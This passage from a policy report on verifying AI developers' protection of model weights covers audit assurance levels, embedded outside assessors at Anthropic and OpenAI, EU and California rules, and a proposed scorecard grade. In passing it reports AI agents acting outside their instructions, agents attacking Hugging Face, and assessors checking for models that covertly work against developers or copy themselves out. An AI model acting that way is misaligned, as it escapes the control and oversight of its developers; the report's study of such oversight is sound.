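| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware suppliers | Possibly early 2027 |
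| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Completely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

For the last two dates, the paper assumed that large investments would begin soon after it came out, and its cost estimates are very rough. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every leading developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI, and some of these organizations would be natural candidates to do the work.

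The AALs describe how confident an auditor is in its findings, whereas RAND's security levels describe the attacker a company can stop. An auditor could therefore establish with high assurance that a company's security is terrible, or report at AAL-1 that it seems to be at SL4. The AAL-1 report would mean little more than that the company's documents looked good.

Suppose a company claims that organised criminals and its own employees can't copy the weights of its best model. At AAL-1, auditors would read the security policy, ask who is responsible for it and collect signed assurances from managers. They might notice that the policy requires two people to approve access while another document lets one administrator approve it alone. But they would have to take the company's word for how many copies of the weights exist. Testing the model through its usual interface wouldn't help, because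 that doesn't show where the weights are stored.

AAL-2 would already be a large improvement. Auditors could sample access records, check whether two people really approved each request, and ask engineers how they get around the rule when in a hurry. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at this level to catch basic failures of security controls.

At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company might be lying. To test the same claim, they would need to account for every copy of the weights, using logs that nobody could alter unnoticed. Several teams, independent of one another, would inspect data centres at short notice and take some hardware apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn a reward for reporting a theft that the company had hidden. These checks would establish what the company's defences are and that they work as described. Auditors would still have to judge whether those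 defences would defeat a determined intelligence service, and RAND's own experts disagreed about that.

### Who has inside access in late 2026?

Two developers began giving outsiders ongoing access in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. In both cases the work is mainly about how models behave.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. This reasoning applies equally well to security.

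Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article for a Ukrainian news site, that the team's six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

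These terms would suit a security audit, and "incidents and practices" is broad enough to include one, but the stated focus is elsewhere. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. METR's assessments concern loss of control over AI, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic's other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture, will test models, their alignment and their safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). None of this work checks how Anthropic stores its weights.

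METR's reviews show how an outsider can vouch for something the public can't read. In March 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report with five redactions (METR, 2026). It judged that publishing any of the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. It also corrected the reason given for one redaction, saying that a passage withheld for "public safety reasons" also concerned operational security.

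An outsider with this kind of access can also disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. Like a company's own capability tests, such a finding can show that the company needs better security for its model weights, but not that this security is in place.

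#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The first assessments in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and will check whether OpenAI would notice.
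- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and plans to test the company's monitoring as well.
- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good.

This list does not include weight theft by people. Apollo and METR might find a model that tries to copy itself out of the company, which would be useful evidence about one threat. An earlier METR visit to OpenAI was similarly narrow. Three researchers spent six days there studying how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face, but the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was out of scope, according to the text republished by beSpacific (2026).

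OpenAI's assessors also work under tighter conditions than METR does at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

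Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These limits would be serious in a security audit, since staff are often the first to know which rules people ignore.

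Giving outsiders access also gives attackers another route in. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to run public models, and in May somebody probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes no sensitive information was taken in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An auditor who knew the weak points in a developer's defences would be a much more attractive target.

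### What do the laws require companies to show?

Unlike most frameworks, the European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to state which attackers their defences are meant to stop. This "Security Goal" must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and the company must adopt measures that meet it. The code lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, controlling access and dealing with insider threats, but a company may replace many of them with others that achieve the same purpose. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download.

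Signatories send their full framework to the EU's AI Office, along with a report on each model. They must also tell the office about serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within days. But they only have to publish summaries where these are necessary for dealing with the risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their security. The regulator may therefore know exactly which attackers a company has promised to stop, while the people rating it do not. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta publicly declined in 2025.

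California's SB-53 requires developers to publish more but sets weaker security requirements. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from being changed or copied by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require the company to specify which attackers it is defending against, so a company can comply by accurately describing modest defences. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity if it explains what kind of information it removed and why.

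SB-53 makes a company's statements slightly better evidence, because it forbids materially false or misleading claims about whether the company follows its framework. It provides less evidence about thefts. A developer has to report stolen weights to the state's Office of Emergency Services only if the theft leads to death or injury, so it would not have to report a spy service that copied a model without hurting anyone. These reports are also exempt from public records requests.

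### A security indicator that a scorecard could use

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to confirm or refute a developer's specific claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't yet make standardised claims that anybody could cleanly check. Both papers are about loss of control. For security, a company can already make such a claim by naming one of RAND's security levels, as DeepMind has done.

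A scorecard could therefore publish two results for each company, side by side. The first would be the attackers that the company says it can stop today, including any exceptions. The second would be a grade for the best evidence behind that claim:

| Grade | Evidence available to the public |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company's word only |
| 1 | A certificate whose published scope includes the systems that hold model weights |
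| 2 | An outside attempt to reach the weights, with its scope and result published |
| 3 | An outside audit against the named attackers, at AAL-2 or higher, with a published verdict |
| 4 | The same, with continuing access and regular updates |

Averaging the two results would repeat the problem with the existing totals, because a company could make up for having no evidence by claiming to stop stronger attackers. An audit would count toward the evidence grade for a year, or until a breach affected the systems it covered, if that happened sooner. Redactions would not lower the evidence grade if the auditor stated that they didn't affect the verdict. A company that published a bad audit would keep its evidence grade, but the scorecard would lower the level of attacker it is credited with stopping to match what the auditor found.

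Anthropic is a good test case because it has published more than most developers. Its ASL-3 standard covers organised criminals and corporate spies but excludes many of the insiders that SL3 should withstand, so the first result would be SL2, plus protection against most outside attackers at SL3.

Anthropic advertises SOC 2 reports and an ISO 27001 certificate to its business customers. These would earn grade 1 only if their published scope included the systems that hold Anthropic's model weights, which the advertisement alone doesn't establish. METR's three-week test wouldn't earn grade 2, because it wasn't an outside attempt to reach the weights. Neither METR's team inside the company nor the planned yearly review would earn grade 3 or 4, because neither is an audit against named attackers.

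Anthropic would get a 0 for evidence, even though it has the best overall result on all three scorecards. The 0 would mean only that readers have to rely on the company's own claims about its defences.

The drawback is that most developers would get a 0 at first. The Future of Life Institute prefers indicators that separate companies, and this grade wouldn't do so until somebody published an audit. The first result would separate them immediately, though, because DeepMind has claimed SL2 and OpenAI names no attackers.

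Moving up would not cost a leading developer much. An audit at AAL-2 might cost around $1 million, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Rivals have also accepted a common assessment before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. That pilot was about misaligned agents, so a security version would need auditors with different skills. Each company would also have to let the auditors publish at least the attackers considered, the systems covered, the date and the verdict.
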